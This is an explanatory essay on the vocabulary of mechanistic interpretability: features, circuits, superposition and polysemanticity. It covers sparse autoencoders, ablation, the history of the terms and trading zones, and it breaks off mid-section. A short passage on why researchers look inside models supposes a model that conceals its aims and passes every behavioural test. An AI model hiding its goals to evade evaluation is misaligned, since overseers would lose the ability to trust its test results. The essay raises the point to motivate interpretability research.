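# Features, circuits, superposition and polysemanticity: whether alignment researchers share a language

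## The four words, the groups that use them, and what it would mean to share them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks turn inputs into outputs, by directly examining the numbers inside them. Its researchers rely on four words: *features* for what a network represents, *circuits* for what carries out its tasks, *superposition* for a layer holding more features than it has dimensions, and *polysemanticity* for a single unit responding to several unrelated things. Many who use these words work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and they disagree widely about what kind of object a trained network is. Their shared vocabulary may mean that they agree on more than they think, or it may hide their disagreements.

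### Neurons, activations and directions

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers of neurons. For each input, a neuron outputs a single number, called its activation. The neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight and adds up the products. In a common simple design, it then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

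Suppose a layer has two neurons and receives three numbers. The first number is 1 if a text is in Arabic and 0 otherwise. The second does the same for texts that contain a date, and the third for computer code. The first neuron has the weights 1, 0 and 0.6, and the second has the weights 0, 1 and 0.8. When only the third number is 1, the activations are (0.6, 0.8), which one can plot as a point on a graph with one axis for each neuron. Real layers have thousands of neurons, so their activation spaces have thousands of dimensions, but the geometry works the same way.

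A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. Taking a reading along the direction (0.6, 0.8) means computing 0.6 times the first neuron's activation plus 0.8 times the second's.

| Text | First neuron | Second neuron | Reading along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic only | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| A date only | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Code only | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Arabic with a date | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |

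Among texts with only one property, code gives the highest reading, so the direction does carry information about code. But the reading is ambiguous, because an Arabic text with a date scores higher than code. The layer can work this way only if the properties rarely occur together.

Most of the models at issue are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of the field, describes a transformer as a stack of components that read from a running total, called the residual stream, and add their results to it. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. Blocks called multilayer perceptrons, which contain neurons like the two above, transform the information at each position. Inside those blocks, the cut-off at zero applies to each neuron separately, so it makes sense to ask what one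 neuron does. No operation singles out the axes of the residual stream in this way, so there is no more reason to expect a single coordinate there to have a meaning than any other direction.

### The four words in the small example

The first neuron in the example is polysemantic because it responds to Arabic and to code, two unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues use the word only if intervening on the neuron also changes the model's behaviour in connection with each concept.

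Superposition is a fact about the whole layer. Three properties share two dimensions, represented by overlapping directions. Here the superposition causes the polysemanticity, but Barez and colleagues warn against inferring superposition from polysemanticity, since neurons can respond to several things even when a network has dimensions to spare.

A circuit is a part of the network, drawn as nodes and connections, that carries out a task. The standard example is a circuit that continues repeated sequences. Given the letters A B C A B, a model should predict C. One attention head copies information about each letter to the next position, so the position holding C also holds information about B. At the final B, a later head uses this information to locate C and raises its probability. The nodes in this circuit are attention heads, but other researchers draw circuits whose nodes are features.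 The survey's definition covers both.

The last word, "feature", causes the most trouble. In the example it could mean any of four things: the property of the text (this is code), the direction (0.6, 0.8) that carries the property, a variable that later steps of the network's own algorithm use, or an entry in a dictionary of directions that a researcher has extracted with a separate tool. The example is constructed so that all four coincide. In a trained model nobody supplies labelled inputs, and researchers may find one without the others. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent many features (the weak form) or all features (the strong form) as directions.

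### How a sparse autoencoder works

The separate tool is usually a sparse autoencoder. Researchers run a large body of text through the model they want to study, record the activations of one layer, and leave the model itself unchanged. They then train a second, much smaller network on the recordings. It treats each recorded list of activations, *h*, as follows:

1. It encodes *h*, by a set of learned weights, as a much longer list *z* with one number for each dictionary entry.
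2. It keeps only a few of the numbers in *z* above zero.
3. It rebuilds the activations. Every entry has its own direction, and the network multiplies each direction by its number in *z* and adds the results to get *ĥ*, an approximation of *h*.

In the classic version, training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ Σ|*z*ᵢ|

The left-hand term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The right-hand term penalizes the total size of the numbers in *z*, and a larger λ gives fewer active entries but a worse copy. Counting the active entries would express the aim more directly, but the count does not change when the weights change slightly, as Barez and colleagues explain, so it cannot guide training by small steps. (A popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the *k* largest numbers.) Designers also hold every dictionary direction at length 1. Otherwise, training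 could shrink the numbers in *z* and lengthen the directions to match, lowering the penalty without making *z* sparser.

Suppose training has found the right dictionary for the two-neuron layer, with (1, 0) for Arabic, (0, 1) for dates and (0.6, 0.8) for code. The activations (0.6, 0.8) can be written as one unit of code, which has a total size of 1, or as 0.6 of Arabic plus 0.8 of dates, which has a total of 1.4. The penalty favors the smaller total, which here is the right answer. But an Arabic text with a date has activations (1, 1). The correct description, one unit of Arabic and one of dates, totals 2, while 1.25 of code plus 0.25 of Arabic gives the same activations and totals only 1.5. An encoder that minimized the total would represent this text as mostly code. The active dictionary entries can therefore fail to match the properties of the input even when every direction in the dictionary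 is correct.

Training doesn't give entries names, so researchers name them by looking at the inputs that activate an entry most strongly, or by intervening along its direction and watching the output. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes both methods. Some entries remain unnamed. *Position* (2025), which favours using sparse autoencoders for discovery, uses "interpretable feature" only for a feature whose values track the presence or absence of a single concept. By this definition, an entry that tracks nothing anyone can describe is still a feature, though not an interpretable one.

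### Ablation and patching

Even if a neuron or direction correlates with a property, the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers run the model, overwrite the activations of one component, let the rest of the computation proceed, and measure how much some metric changes, such as the gap between the scores the model gives to the right answer and a wrong one.

Ablation replaces a component's value with one meant to carry no information, commonly zero or the component's average. The choice can greatly affect the result. In the example, the reading along the code direction is 1.0 on code alone. Setting the second neuron to zero lowers the reading to 0.36, which makes the neuron look essential. If it is instead set to 0.7, its average over the four texts in the table, the reading is 0.92 and the neuron looks almost unimportant. Both figures are correct, but zero is an unusual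 value for this neuron on such texts, while the average happens to be close to the value code produces.

Patching replaces a component's activation with its activation from a run on a different input. If a researcher copies the second neuron's value on code, 0.8, into a run on Arabic text, the code reading rises from 0.6 to 1.24. Path patching changes only what one component passes to another, which tests a single connection in a proposed circuit.

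With these tools, researchers can test a claim about a circuit in two ways. The circuit is necessary if removing it breaks the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when they overwrite everything outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted input. Few circuits are small and pass both tests. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit usually explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour, so two researchers can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether they have found "the" circuit.

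### Why alignment researchers look inside, and which groups do

The case for looking inside a model starts from the fact that behavioural tests can confirm a capability but not its absence. A model that conceals its aims may also pass every test its developers think of. Barez and colleagues include detecting hidden deception and guaranteeing behaviour beyond the tested inputs among the tasks that require knowledge of a model's mechanisms. They caution, however, that locating a mechanism does not by itself let anyone control it.

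*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a hope called "enumerative safety". Researchers would list all of a model's features, explain its computations in terms of that list, and so guarantee that the model will not do dangerous things such as deceive. This hope depends heavily on what a feature is. There may be a complete list to find if features are the variables of the model's own algorithm, but if they are dictionary entries, the length of the list depends on the dictionary size researchers choose.

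The research programmes whose usage is at issue fall roughly into two camps. Experimental programmes start from what researchers can find and test in trained models:

- Anthropic's interpretability team published the papers that gave "superposition" its current sense and brought sparse autoencoders to large models.
- Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers have released large collections of sparse autoencoders, and have since argued for judging methods by their practical results.
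- Work on causal abstraction, by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, checks whether parts of a network line up with the variables of a simpler causal model.
- Parameter decomposition takes apart a network's weights instead of its activations.

Theory-led programmes start from a mathematical account of what structure a model must have:

- Developmental interpretability follows structure as it forms in training, with tools from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics.
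- Computational mechanics is a theory from physics about what a predictor has to retain of the past.
- The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with John Wentworth, holds that very different learners settle on the same high-level summaries of the world.

The border between the camps is not sharp. Causal abstraction, for one, has a formal theory of its own.

### One word, several theories

Other sciences have faced the same question, and the most pessimistic answer is incommensurability, an idea that Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend popularised in 1962 (the 2020 *Distill* essay that launched the study of circuits borrowed from Kuhn). The word means "having no common measure". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, rival theories keep many of the same terms but give them different meanings and use them to refer to different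 things. For example, "planet" included the sun but not the earth in Ptolemy's astronomy, and the earth but not the sun in Copernicus's.

Philosophers disagree about how deep the trouble goes. Shapere (1998), in *Incommensurability*, takes Kuhn and Feyerabend to hold that Newton's and Einstein's concepts of mass are too different to compare at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Kuhn repeatedly denied this. In his later version, translation fails between small clusters of terms that define one another, but the theories can still be compared. This milder version is more useful for interpretability, where researchers from rival programmes compare results.

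The historian Peter Galison studied how physicists work in practice. Experimenters and theorists in twentieth-century physics had separate journals, conferences and standards of proof, and they often disagreed about which entities exist. By Kuhn's criteria they should have talked past each other, but mostly they did not. In *Trading Zone*, a chapter of his 1997 book *Image and Logic*, Galison borrows an explanation from anthropology. Two peoples can agree on rules of exchange while attaching utterly different significance to the goods, and even to the exchange itself. A trading zone is a setting in which scientific groups do the same with results, instruments and words.

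His main case is mass, which Kuhn and Feyerabend had also used as an example. Early in the twentieth century, Max Abraham and Hendrik Lorentz held that an electron's mass comes entirely from its interaction with its own electromagnetic field. Abraham's electron was a rigid sphere, while Lorentz's flattened as it moved. Henri Poincaré added a force to stop the flattened electron from blowing apart. Einstein began from clocks and rulers instead of trying to derive mass from electromagnetism. Meanwhile, the experimenters Kaufmann and Bucherer sent fast electrons through electric and magnetic fields to measure their mass at right angles to their motion.

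All four theorists accepted that these measurements bore on their theories. When Kaufmann's results went against him, Lorentz conceded defeat and wrote that he was "at the end of my Latin". Einstein doubted the quality of Kaufmann's experiment but not its relevance, and he worked out predictions of the same quantity for experimenters to check. The theorists agreed on how to make the measurement and which theories a given result would count against, but this agreement did not settle what mass is.

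Groups can work together with even less agreement than this. Galison, in *Trading with the Enemy* (2010), describes how string theorists and geometers, neither of whom could follow the other's methods, each counted the same family of curves. The physicists got 317,206,375 and the mathematicians got 2,682,549,425. The mathematicians then found an error in their computer program, and their corrected answer matched the physicists'. Comparing a single number had been enough to expose the mistake, and joint papers and conferences followed. Galison cautions, though, that local coordination does not guarantee progress toward the truth. By the same reasoning, general agreement on how to train and score sparse autoencoders is weak evidence that models are made of the things they find.

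A related idea focuses on what groups share rather than the setting in which they work together. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines a zoology museum in Berkeley where amateur collectors, professional biologists, a wealthy patron and university administrators worked together for decades without agreeing on the purpose of the work. It defines a boundary object as something flexible enough for each group to adapt to its own needs but stable enough for all of them to recognise as the same thing. California was a boundary object for the museum's collectors and biologists, whose maps had the same outline of the state, although the collectors' maps showed trails and campsites and the biologists' maps showed shaded ecological zones.

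Star and Griesemer also credit the museum's strict rules for labelling and preserving specimens. The rules covered only how to do the job, so collectors could contribute without accepting a theory of evolution. Ablation and patching may play a similar role in interpretability, and a public collection of sparse autoencoders somewhat resembles the museum. "Feature" is a good candidate for a boundary object too, which would explain why it is both useful and hard to define.

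### Four questions about a shared word

To say that two groups "share a language" is therefore to make several claims at once, and it helps to ask about them separately.

1. Do the groups give the same definition? Matching sentences are not quite enough, because the words inside them can differ. Barez and colleagues define a feature by way of a "concept", and allow that some concepts have no natural human description. *Position* also ties features to concepts, but works with concepts as descriptions in natural language.
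2. Do they pick out the same cases? Given the same model, they would point to the same features, or draw the same circuit.
3. Do they draw the same conclusions from those cases, for instance about what the model will do on new inputs, or whether it is safe?
4. Do they assume the same thing about models, such as that a trained network consists of features at all?

These questions can have different answers for the same word. Abraham and Einstein defined mass differently and disagreed about what the world is made of, yet they accepted the same measurement as evidence for or against their theories. This pattern is typical of a trading zone. Ptolemy's followers and Copernicus's disagreed about both the definition of "planet" and which objects were planets, which is much closer to what Kuhn had in mind.

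Two researchers might agree that a dictionary entry becomes active on Arabic text, and that ablating it makes the model worse at predicting Arabic, but disagree about what the entry represents. One believes it corresponds to a variable for "this text is Arabic" in the model's own algorithm, while the other believes it is a convenient summary of some structure that is not made of directions. If they only want to suppress Arabic output, they can work together for years without noticing this disagreement. But if someone proposes to certify a model as honest because its dictionary has no entry for deception, whether the certificate is useful at all depends on which researcher is right.

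## Word histories: neuroscience, linguistics and machine learning before 2020

An entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary may be a variable in the model's own algorithm or just a summary that suits the researcher. People held both views of "features" long before anyone trained one. All four words come from other fields, where they carried assumptions. Some of those assumptions may survive, but a word's history can't establish what its users mean by it now. Chemists still say "atom", from the Greek for "uncuttable", though they know atoms can be split. The history can suggest which readings to look for and explain why one of them comes naturally to people with a certain training.

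The evidence for borrowing varies in strength. Authors who cite an older work, or thank somebody for an idea, evidently had the older use in mind. If two fields just use the same word for similar things, they may have chosen it independently.

### Feature detectors in frogs, cats and machines

Until the late 1950s, physiologists mostly tested the retina with small spots of light. Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959), in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, tried a wider range of stimuli. They recorded from single fibres in a frog's optic nerve while moving objects in front of its eye, and identified four main groups of fibres. The group they found most remarkable, the "net convexity detectors", responded to small dark objects and to corners but not to straight edges. These fibres did not respond when the researchers moved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the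 eye. They responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the researchers fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together.

To name a fibre, Lettvin and colleagues looked for the stimulus that caused the most activity, then for the aspect of it that mattered, so that varying everything else made little difference. The method assumes that a fibre has one such aspect. It also allows more than one description of the same fibre, and they were tempted to call the convexity detectors "bug perceivers". A black disk on a magnet excites these fibres too, so "bug perceiver" is a claim about what the response is for, which recordings from the fibre alone cannot establish.

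Lettvin and colleagues used the word "feature" only loosely, writing that each fibre measures "a certain feature" of the light falling on an area. Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, applied the engineers' term "feature extraction" to what the frog's cells do. He also called the particular pattern that sets off a cell its "trigger feature". In this usage, a feature is something in the stimulus that a cell detects.

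Barlow had recorded from the same kind of cell years before and admitted to missing something. Some cells seemed to prefer movement in one direction, but not the direction Barlow's hypothesis required, so Barlow rejected the hypothesis and did not pursue the result. The feature a physiologist assigns to a cell depends a good deal on what the physiologist thought to try.

The connection with engineering is well documented. In a footnote, Lettvin and colleagues thank Oliver Selfridge, a pioneer of machine pattern recognition, whose experiments had helped to "drive us to this work". Selfridge confirmed the influence when Husbands interviewed him in 2006 (*An Interview with Oliver Selfridge*). He had shared lodgings with two of the frog paper's authors, and one of his early papers had discussed how a machine might recognise a square from features such as lines and corners. He added that many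 others probably came to the idea independently. Neuroscientists therefore got at least part of the idea of a "feature" from people trying to build machines, so the term was not simply a biological one that computer scientists later took over.

Selfridge (1959), in *Pandemonium*, proposed a machine made of simple processors called demons. Each computational demon detects some feature of an image. A cognitive demon for each letter of the alphabet adds up their outputs with different weights, and a decision demon picks the letter with the highest total. The machine learns by adjusting the weights. It can also discard computational demons that contribute little and create new ones by altering or combining the rest, so people did not have to choose every feature. Pandemonium selects features by how useful they are to the next stage, whereas the frog experiments had shown what makes a fibre active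 but much less about what the brain does with the result.

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel extended the approach to the visual cortex of cats. They found "simple" cells that respond to a bar at a particular angle and position, and "complex" cells that respond to the same angle at a range of positions. Selfridge told Husbands that Hubel and Wiesel had taken both the ideas and the microelectrodes from Lettvin's work, and had given him no credit in their Nobel lectures. The charge about the electrodes looks doubtful. In *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) describes developing a tungsten microelectrode when he started at the Walter Reed Army Institute, where he was already in his third year by early 1958. Lettvin's group used a platinum-tipped design adapted from other researchers. Selfridge was an old friend of Lettvin's, so his complaint is weak evidence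 that Hubel and Wiesel borrowed the ideas.

In 1972, Barlow's *Single Units and Sensation* set out five "dogmas", the strongest statement of what feature detectors implied. One is that understanding the nervous system requires studying it at the level of interactions between cells, rather than at a coarser or finer level. Another is that the senses represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. Barlow also proposed that perception corresponds to the activity of a small number of high-level neurons, each representing something about as complex as what a word names, and that faster firing indicates greater certainty that the thing is present.

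A good sparse autoencoder comes close to this picture. It has a few active entries, each of which can be named and varies in strength, but the entries are directions rather than cells. The technique owes something to neuroscience. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trace it to earlier work on sparse coding, including that of the vision researcher Bruno Olshausen, but say they apply it in reverse. Neuroscientists usually think of neurons as a sparse code for the input, while interpretability researchers look for a sparse code hidden behind the neurons.

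### From measured features to learned ones

In ordinary machine learning, a feature is a measured property of each example, such as the number of capital letters in an email, and it fills one column in a table of data. A person chooses the features, and the algorithm learns only how much weight to give each one.

Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks with several layers, changed this. When David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised it in *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (1986), they wrote that the units inside a network come to represent important features of the task, then praised the method's ability to create useful new features. In the first remark, features belong to the task and the network represents them, whereas in the second the network creates them. Both uses are natural, and readers have had little reason to notice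 the switch.

A "corner feature" can be a cell's response, an input column or a learned representation, and each calls for different evidence. A physiologist might mean that a cell fires most when a corner crosses its part of the retina, which could be wrong if the cell also responds to something nobody has tried. A programmer might mean a column of numbers, filled in by a routine that counts the corners in each scanned letter. The column may be useless for telling letters apart, but we know what it measures. A researcher who has trained a network on the scanned letters might mean something in its hidden layer, which nobody specified. It may not match corners very well, or it may match them perfectly while the later layers don't use it. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", which is broad enough to cover all three.

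A learned feature also doesn't have to make sense to people. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues treated any function from images to numbers as a feature, and counted it as useful if it correlates with the correct label. They made tiny changes to images that caused a network to misclassify them, relabelled each image with that wrong class, and trained a new network on the result. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, but the new network classified ordinary images far better than chance. It must have learned from patterns that people do not see but that predict the class of real images. This definition of "feature" gives no reason to expect that people could understand a list of a model's features.

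Researchers also disagreed about where learned features are. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues, in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, collected the images that most strongly activated single neurons, and did the same for random directions in the same layer. The images for each neuron or direction seemed to share a theme. This is a problem for the method of Lettvin and colleagues, because it suggests that one can find a plausible name for almost any direction by looking at what activates it most.

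A different tradition, disentanglement, aimed to train networks whose representations would separate the "factors of variation" in the data, such as the lighting and angle of a face. Elhage and colleagues say this work often assumes a small number of important variables, while they were concerned with large numbers of rare ones. A disentanglement researcher would expect perhaps a few dozen features in a model, while someone who shared Elhage and colleagues' view would expect perhaps millions.

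Olah and colleagues drew most openly on visual neuroscience. To argue that certain neurons detect curves, they showed which photographs activate the neurons most, tested them with artificial curves, and plotted their responses against the angle of the curve. They describe these as classic methods from visual neuroscience and cite Hubel and Wiesel. They also thank the neuroscientist Brian Wandell, who had urged them to think in terms of families of neurons and to stop relying on plots of response against angle. Unlike physiologists, they could read the connections between neurons directly from the weights, then write replacement weights by hand and check that the result behaved similarly.

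### Circuits

Engineers design electronic circuits from components with known properties. In the late 1930s Claude Shannon showed that the algebra of logic can describe circuits of switches, and theorists now use "Boolean circuit" for a mathematical object, a loop-free diagram of AND, OR and NOT gates. Given the diagram, one can prove what it computes. A neural circuit is a set of nerve cells and the connections between them. Anatomists can trace the connections, but finding out what the circuit does takes experiments.

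People began to mix these senses early on. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who were later among the authors of the frog paper, showed how idealised neurons that are either on or off could carry out logical operations. Barlow used the same language in 1969 to compare two explanations of how cells become selective. In the scheme of Hubel and Wiesel, a cell fires for a whole bar because it adds up the activity of cells that respond to parts of the bar, which works roughly like a logical AND. A cell further on collects the responses of many bar detectors with the same angle and different positions, which works like an OR. Barlow and W. R. Levick, studying cells in the rabbit's retina that respond to movement in one direction, proposed that an inhibitory neuron vetoes the response to movement the other way. In simplified form, their rule for the next cell along is

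fires = (*e*₁ or *e*₂ or …) and not (*i*₁ or *i*₂ or …)

where the *e*'s are inputs that excite the cell and the *i*'s are inputs that inhibit it. Either wiring could produce a selective cell, so knowing what a cell responds to doesn't reveal the circuit behind it. Barlow also conceded that the formula treats every variable as on or off, "whereas we know that they are not".

This matters for neural networks, whose activations vary continuously. Olah and colleagues report circuits that implement AND, OR and XOR (one or the other but not both). They also describe a pattern they call "unioning over cases", in which a network detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately and then combines them. This pattern closely resembles the OR step in the cat's cortex, but they don't credit Hubel and Wiesel for it, and engineers would have found the same solution obvious.

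The phrase "circuit motif" has a clearer origin. Olah and colleagues took it from systems biology, citing Uri Alon's textbook and crediting Nikita Obidin and Nick Barry with introducing one of them to the idea. Biologists had given "motif" a statistical meaning. In *Network Motifs* (2002), Ron Milo, Alon and colleagues looked for small wiring patterns that occur much more often in a real network than in randomised networks whose nodes have the same numbers of connections. In the gene regulation network of the bacterium *E. coli*, they counted 40 examples of a pattern called the feed-forward loop, against about 7 in the randomised versions.

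In a feed-forward loop, the wiring by itself suggests a function. Gene X activates gene Y, and both act on gene Z. If Z needs both, it switches on only when the signal from X lasts long enough for Y's product to build up, so the loop filters out brief pulses.

The biologists' reasoning about motifs does not carry over easily to neural networks. Most pairs of genes have no direct connection, so finding a connection is informative. In a typical neural network, each neuron connects to most or all of the neurons in the next layer, so the pattern is in the sizes of the weights and in what the neurons at either end represent. Olah and colleagues kept the biologists' hope that a few recurring patterns would explain many circuits. However, they called something a motif if they saw it repeatedly, without applying the biologists' test of comparison against randomised networks.

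### Superposition

In physics, superposition is a property of linear systems. When two waves meet, the combined wave is the sum of the two. In quantum mechanics, a particle's spin can be in a superposition of "up" and "down", meaning that its state is a weighted sum of the two. There are still only two dimensions and two basic states. Whether a state counts as a superposition depends on the choice of axes, since a spin that is a sum of up and down along one axis may be purely "up" along another. A layer with two neurons and two features would closely resemble this case if the features were at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to the neurons. Interpretability researchers would not call this arrangement superposition, because the features don't outnumber the dimensions.

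Connectionists, who in the 1980s and 1990s used neural networks as models of the mind, had a sense of their own. Paul Smolensky, in a 1990 paper on what are known as tensor product representations, wanted a network to represent "Mary thanked John" without confusing it with "John thanked Mary". Smolensky assigned a vector to each role (agent, patient) and to each person. Multiplying a role by a person gives a grid of numbers that represents the pair, and the whole sentence is the sum of the grids:

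*S* = agent ⊗ Mary + patient ⊗ John

Multiplying *S* by the agent vector recovers who did the thanking. If the role vectors are at right angles and have length 1, the result is exactly Mary. If instead agent is (1, 0) and patient is (0.6, 0.8), their overlap is 0.6 and the result is Mary + 0.6 John. A better-chosen query can remove this error because there are only two roles in two dimensions. With three roles in two dimensions, no linear query can remove it for every role, and superposition now refers to this kind of crowding. Smolensky treated crowding only as a limit, near which the method would gradually lose accuracy. He used the sum to represent a whole structure of roles and fillers.

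In *What Is the "D" in "PDP"?* (1991), the philosopher Tim van Gelder defined distributed representation as superposition, meaning that many items are represented over the same resources and no part of the representation belongs to one item alone. The weights of a network that has learned many associations are an example, since each weight helps to store all of them. Van Gelder contrasted this with a conventional computer memory, where each item has its own address. He wanted to show that a system can represent things without having a separate part for each of them. The emphasis now common in interpretability is almost the reverse, with Elhage and colleagues seeing superposition as hiding separate features that researchers might still recover.

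"Distributed representation" is also ambiguous, because writers have used it for two different kinds of code. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the difference with sixteen pictures, covering every combination of four shapes and four colours. A "local" code uses sixteen neurons, one for each picture. One kind of distributed code breaks the pictures down into independent properties, using four neurons for shape and four for colour, so that each neuron helps represent several pictures. The other kind uses just four neurons, each on or off, which gives 2⁴ = 16 patterns, so it represents more pictures than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues also note that every neuron can help represent every input without any superposition in their sense, as long as the features are at right angles.

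Smolensky's original problem, keeping track of what goes with what, comes up only in a note, where they call it the binding problem and say that their work does not address it. When a model as they describe it is shown a red triangle and a blue square, four features are active (red, blue, triangle and square), but nothing records which colour goes with which shape.

The earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that Elhage and colleagues knew of was by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, rather than by Smolensky or van Gelder. Arora's group studied word embeddings, the vectors that language software uses to represent words. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2018) asked how embeddings represent a word with several meanings, such as "tie", which can mean a garment or a drawn match. The researchers took two unrelated words, replaced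 every occurrence of either with a single invented word, and trained new embeddings. The invented word's vector was close to a weighted sum of the two original vectors. They then used sparse coding to break up the vectors of real words, describing each word with at most five of about 2,000 "atoms of discourse", which far outnumbered the embeddings' few hundred dimensions.

The work of Arora and colleagues already contains most of the present picture: more directions than dimensions, few of them active at once, and a dictionary that recovers them. But it isn't clear that circuits researchers took the word "superposition" from it. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues wrote "we call this phenomenon superposition" and cited none of these earlier works. According to Elhage and colleagues, the circuits researchers reached the idea in parallel, while wondering how a network could tell apart the several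 meanings of a single neuron. Gabriel Goh, who had applied the idea of sparse atoms to other kinds of embeddings, also co-wrote *Zoom In*, so a common source is likely, though undocumented. The word had at least one other sense by then. In 2019, Brian Cheung and colleagues had used it for storing several complete models in one set of weights.

### Neurons with several meanings

Linguists call a word polysemous if its senses are related, like the mouth of a person and the mouth of a river, and call words homonyms if they only happen to share a form, like the bank of a river and a bank that lends money. By this standard the term "polysemantic neuron" is misleading. The best-known example, a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, counts as polysemantic because cats and cars are unrelated, but a linguist would call a word with such unrelated meanings a homonym. Arora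 and colleagues also blurred the distinction when they tested a theory of "polysemy" by merging unrelated words. Olah and colleagues cite no linguist, so "polysemantic" and the linguists' "polysemous" may share only their Greek roots.

Olah and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune on "multifaceted" neurons. One of its examples is a neuron for the category "grocery store", which has to respond both to rows of produce and to a shop front. The usual way of visualising a neuron, generating one image that activates it as strongly as possible, tends to jumble such cases together. Nguyen and colleagues instead sorted the images that activate a neuron into clusters and generated a separate picture for each cluster. They considered the variety normal, because grocery stores look different inside and out. Olah and colleagues kept "multifaceted" as the broader term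 and used "polysemantic" for neurons whose facets share no common concept. Deciding whether a neuron is polysemantic therefore requires a judgement about which facets belong together, which can't be made from the activations alone.

Polysemantic neurons troubled Olah and colleagues partly because a single weight between two such neurons can stand for many connections. If each neuron has five meanings, the weight stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can examine them one at a time.

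Neuroscientists had seen neurons like this in the brain and drawn nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The Importance of Mixed Selectivity in Complex Cognitive Tasks* (2013), Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember a sequence of two objects, then recognise it on some trials and reproduce it on others. Many neurons responded to combinations of the task, the objects and their order, and their responses were hard to explain by any one of these alone.

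To see why such neurons might be useful, suppose that neuron A is active on recall trials and neuron B is active when the object is a flower. The animal should look left if exactly one of the two neurons is active.

| Trial | A | B | Mixed neuron | A + B − 2 × mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, apple | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall, apple | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recognition, flower | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
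| Recall, flower | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No weighted sum of A and B alone can separate the two middle rows from the top and bottom rows. For any choice of weights, the totals for the middle rows add up to the same number as the totals for the other two, so the middle pair cannot both be above a threshold while the other pair are both below it. With a third neuron that is active only when A and B are both active, the simple sum in the last column gives the right answer. This neuron has to mix A and B nonlinearly, because one that only added them would contribute nothing new.

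Rigotti and colleagues measured this benefit as dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions that the population's activity spans across conditions. Dimensionality was high when the monkeys got the task right and fell when they made errors, although activity on error trials still contained information about which objects they had seen. The mixing is therefore correlated with success at the task, but this does not prove that it causes the success.

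*Zoom In* does not cite this work, and the two views conflict less than they seem to. A code that is convenient for the neurons that read it next can still be very hard for a person to understand. The example may also involve less mixing than its name suggests. Someone who studies the monkey in terms of tasks and objects will say the third neuron mixes two variables, while someone who counts "recalling a flower" as a feature will say it has only one meaning.

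## Definitions in the founding papers and how they changed from 2020 to 2026

Whether a neuron mixes two variables or has one meaning depends on what counts as a feature, and the researchers who began the study of circuits never settled on a definition. Between 2020 and 2026 they revised the definition of "feature" several times and described circuits in terms of new components, but kept both words. Much of this change happened within a single group. Chris Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In*, is also an author of the later Anthropic papers that changed its terms, so differences in usage don't always reflect a division between rival groups.

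### Three claims and a glossary

Olah and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI, worked mainly on InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. In March 2020 they made three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can rigorously study and understand them.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits, which people can also study and understand.
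3. Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. They called this universality.

They meant these both as empirical claims about what networks are like and as normative claims about how it is useful to think of them. A researcher may find it useful to describe a network by its features without believing that the network consists of them. Such a researcher could still use every technique in the essay, so we can't tell from the techniques researchers use whether they accept the empirical claims.

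Olah and colleagues deliberately stated their claims strongly. They followed the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of them, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

Their glossary defines a feature much more broadly than the first claim suggests, as a scalar function of the input, meaning any rule that assigns one number to each input. The features inside a network are directions, and often just neurons, so every direction in a layer is a feature, including those that make no sense to anyone. A feature is "meaningful" if it genuinely responds to a property that people can put into words, "pure" if it responds to one underlying variable, and "polysemantic" if it responds to several unrelated ones. The neuron for cat faces, car fronts and cat legs is therefore a feature, though most later authors would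 say instead that it responds to several features.

These terms make it possible to check the first claim, that the features found in networks are typically meaningful. Olah and colleagues believed this after thousands of hours of looking at neurons, but knew that many researchers did not. Some thought that vision networks mostly detect texture. Olah and colleagues wrote that the dispute was hard to pin down partly because people had no clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a detector for a texture that usually accompanies the object.

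### Seven arguments about curves

Their main example is a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular angle. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves:

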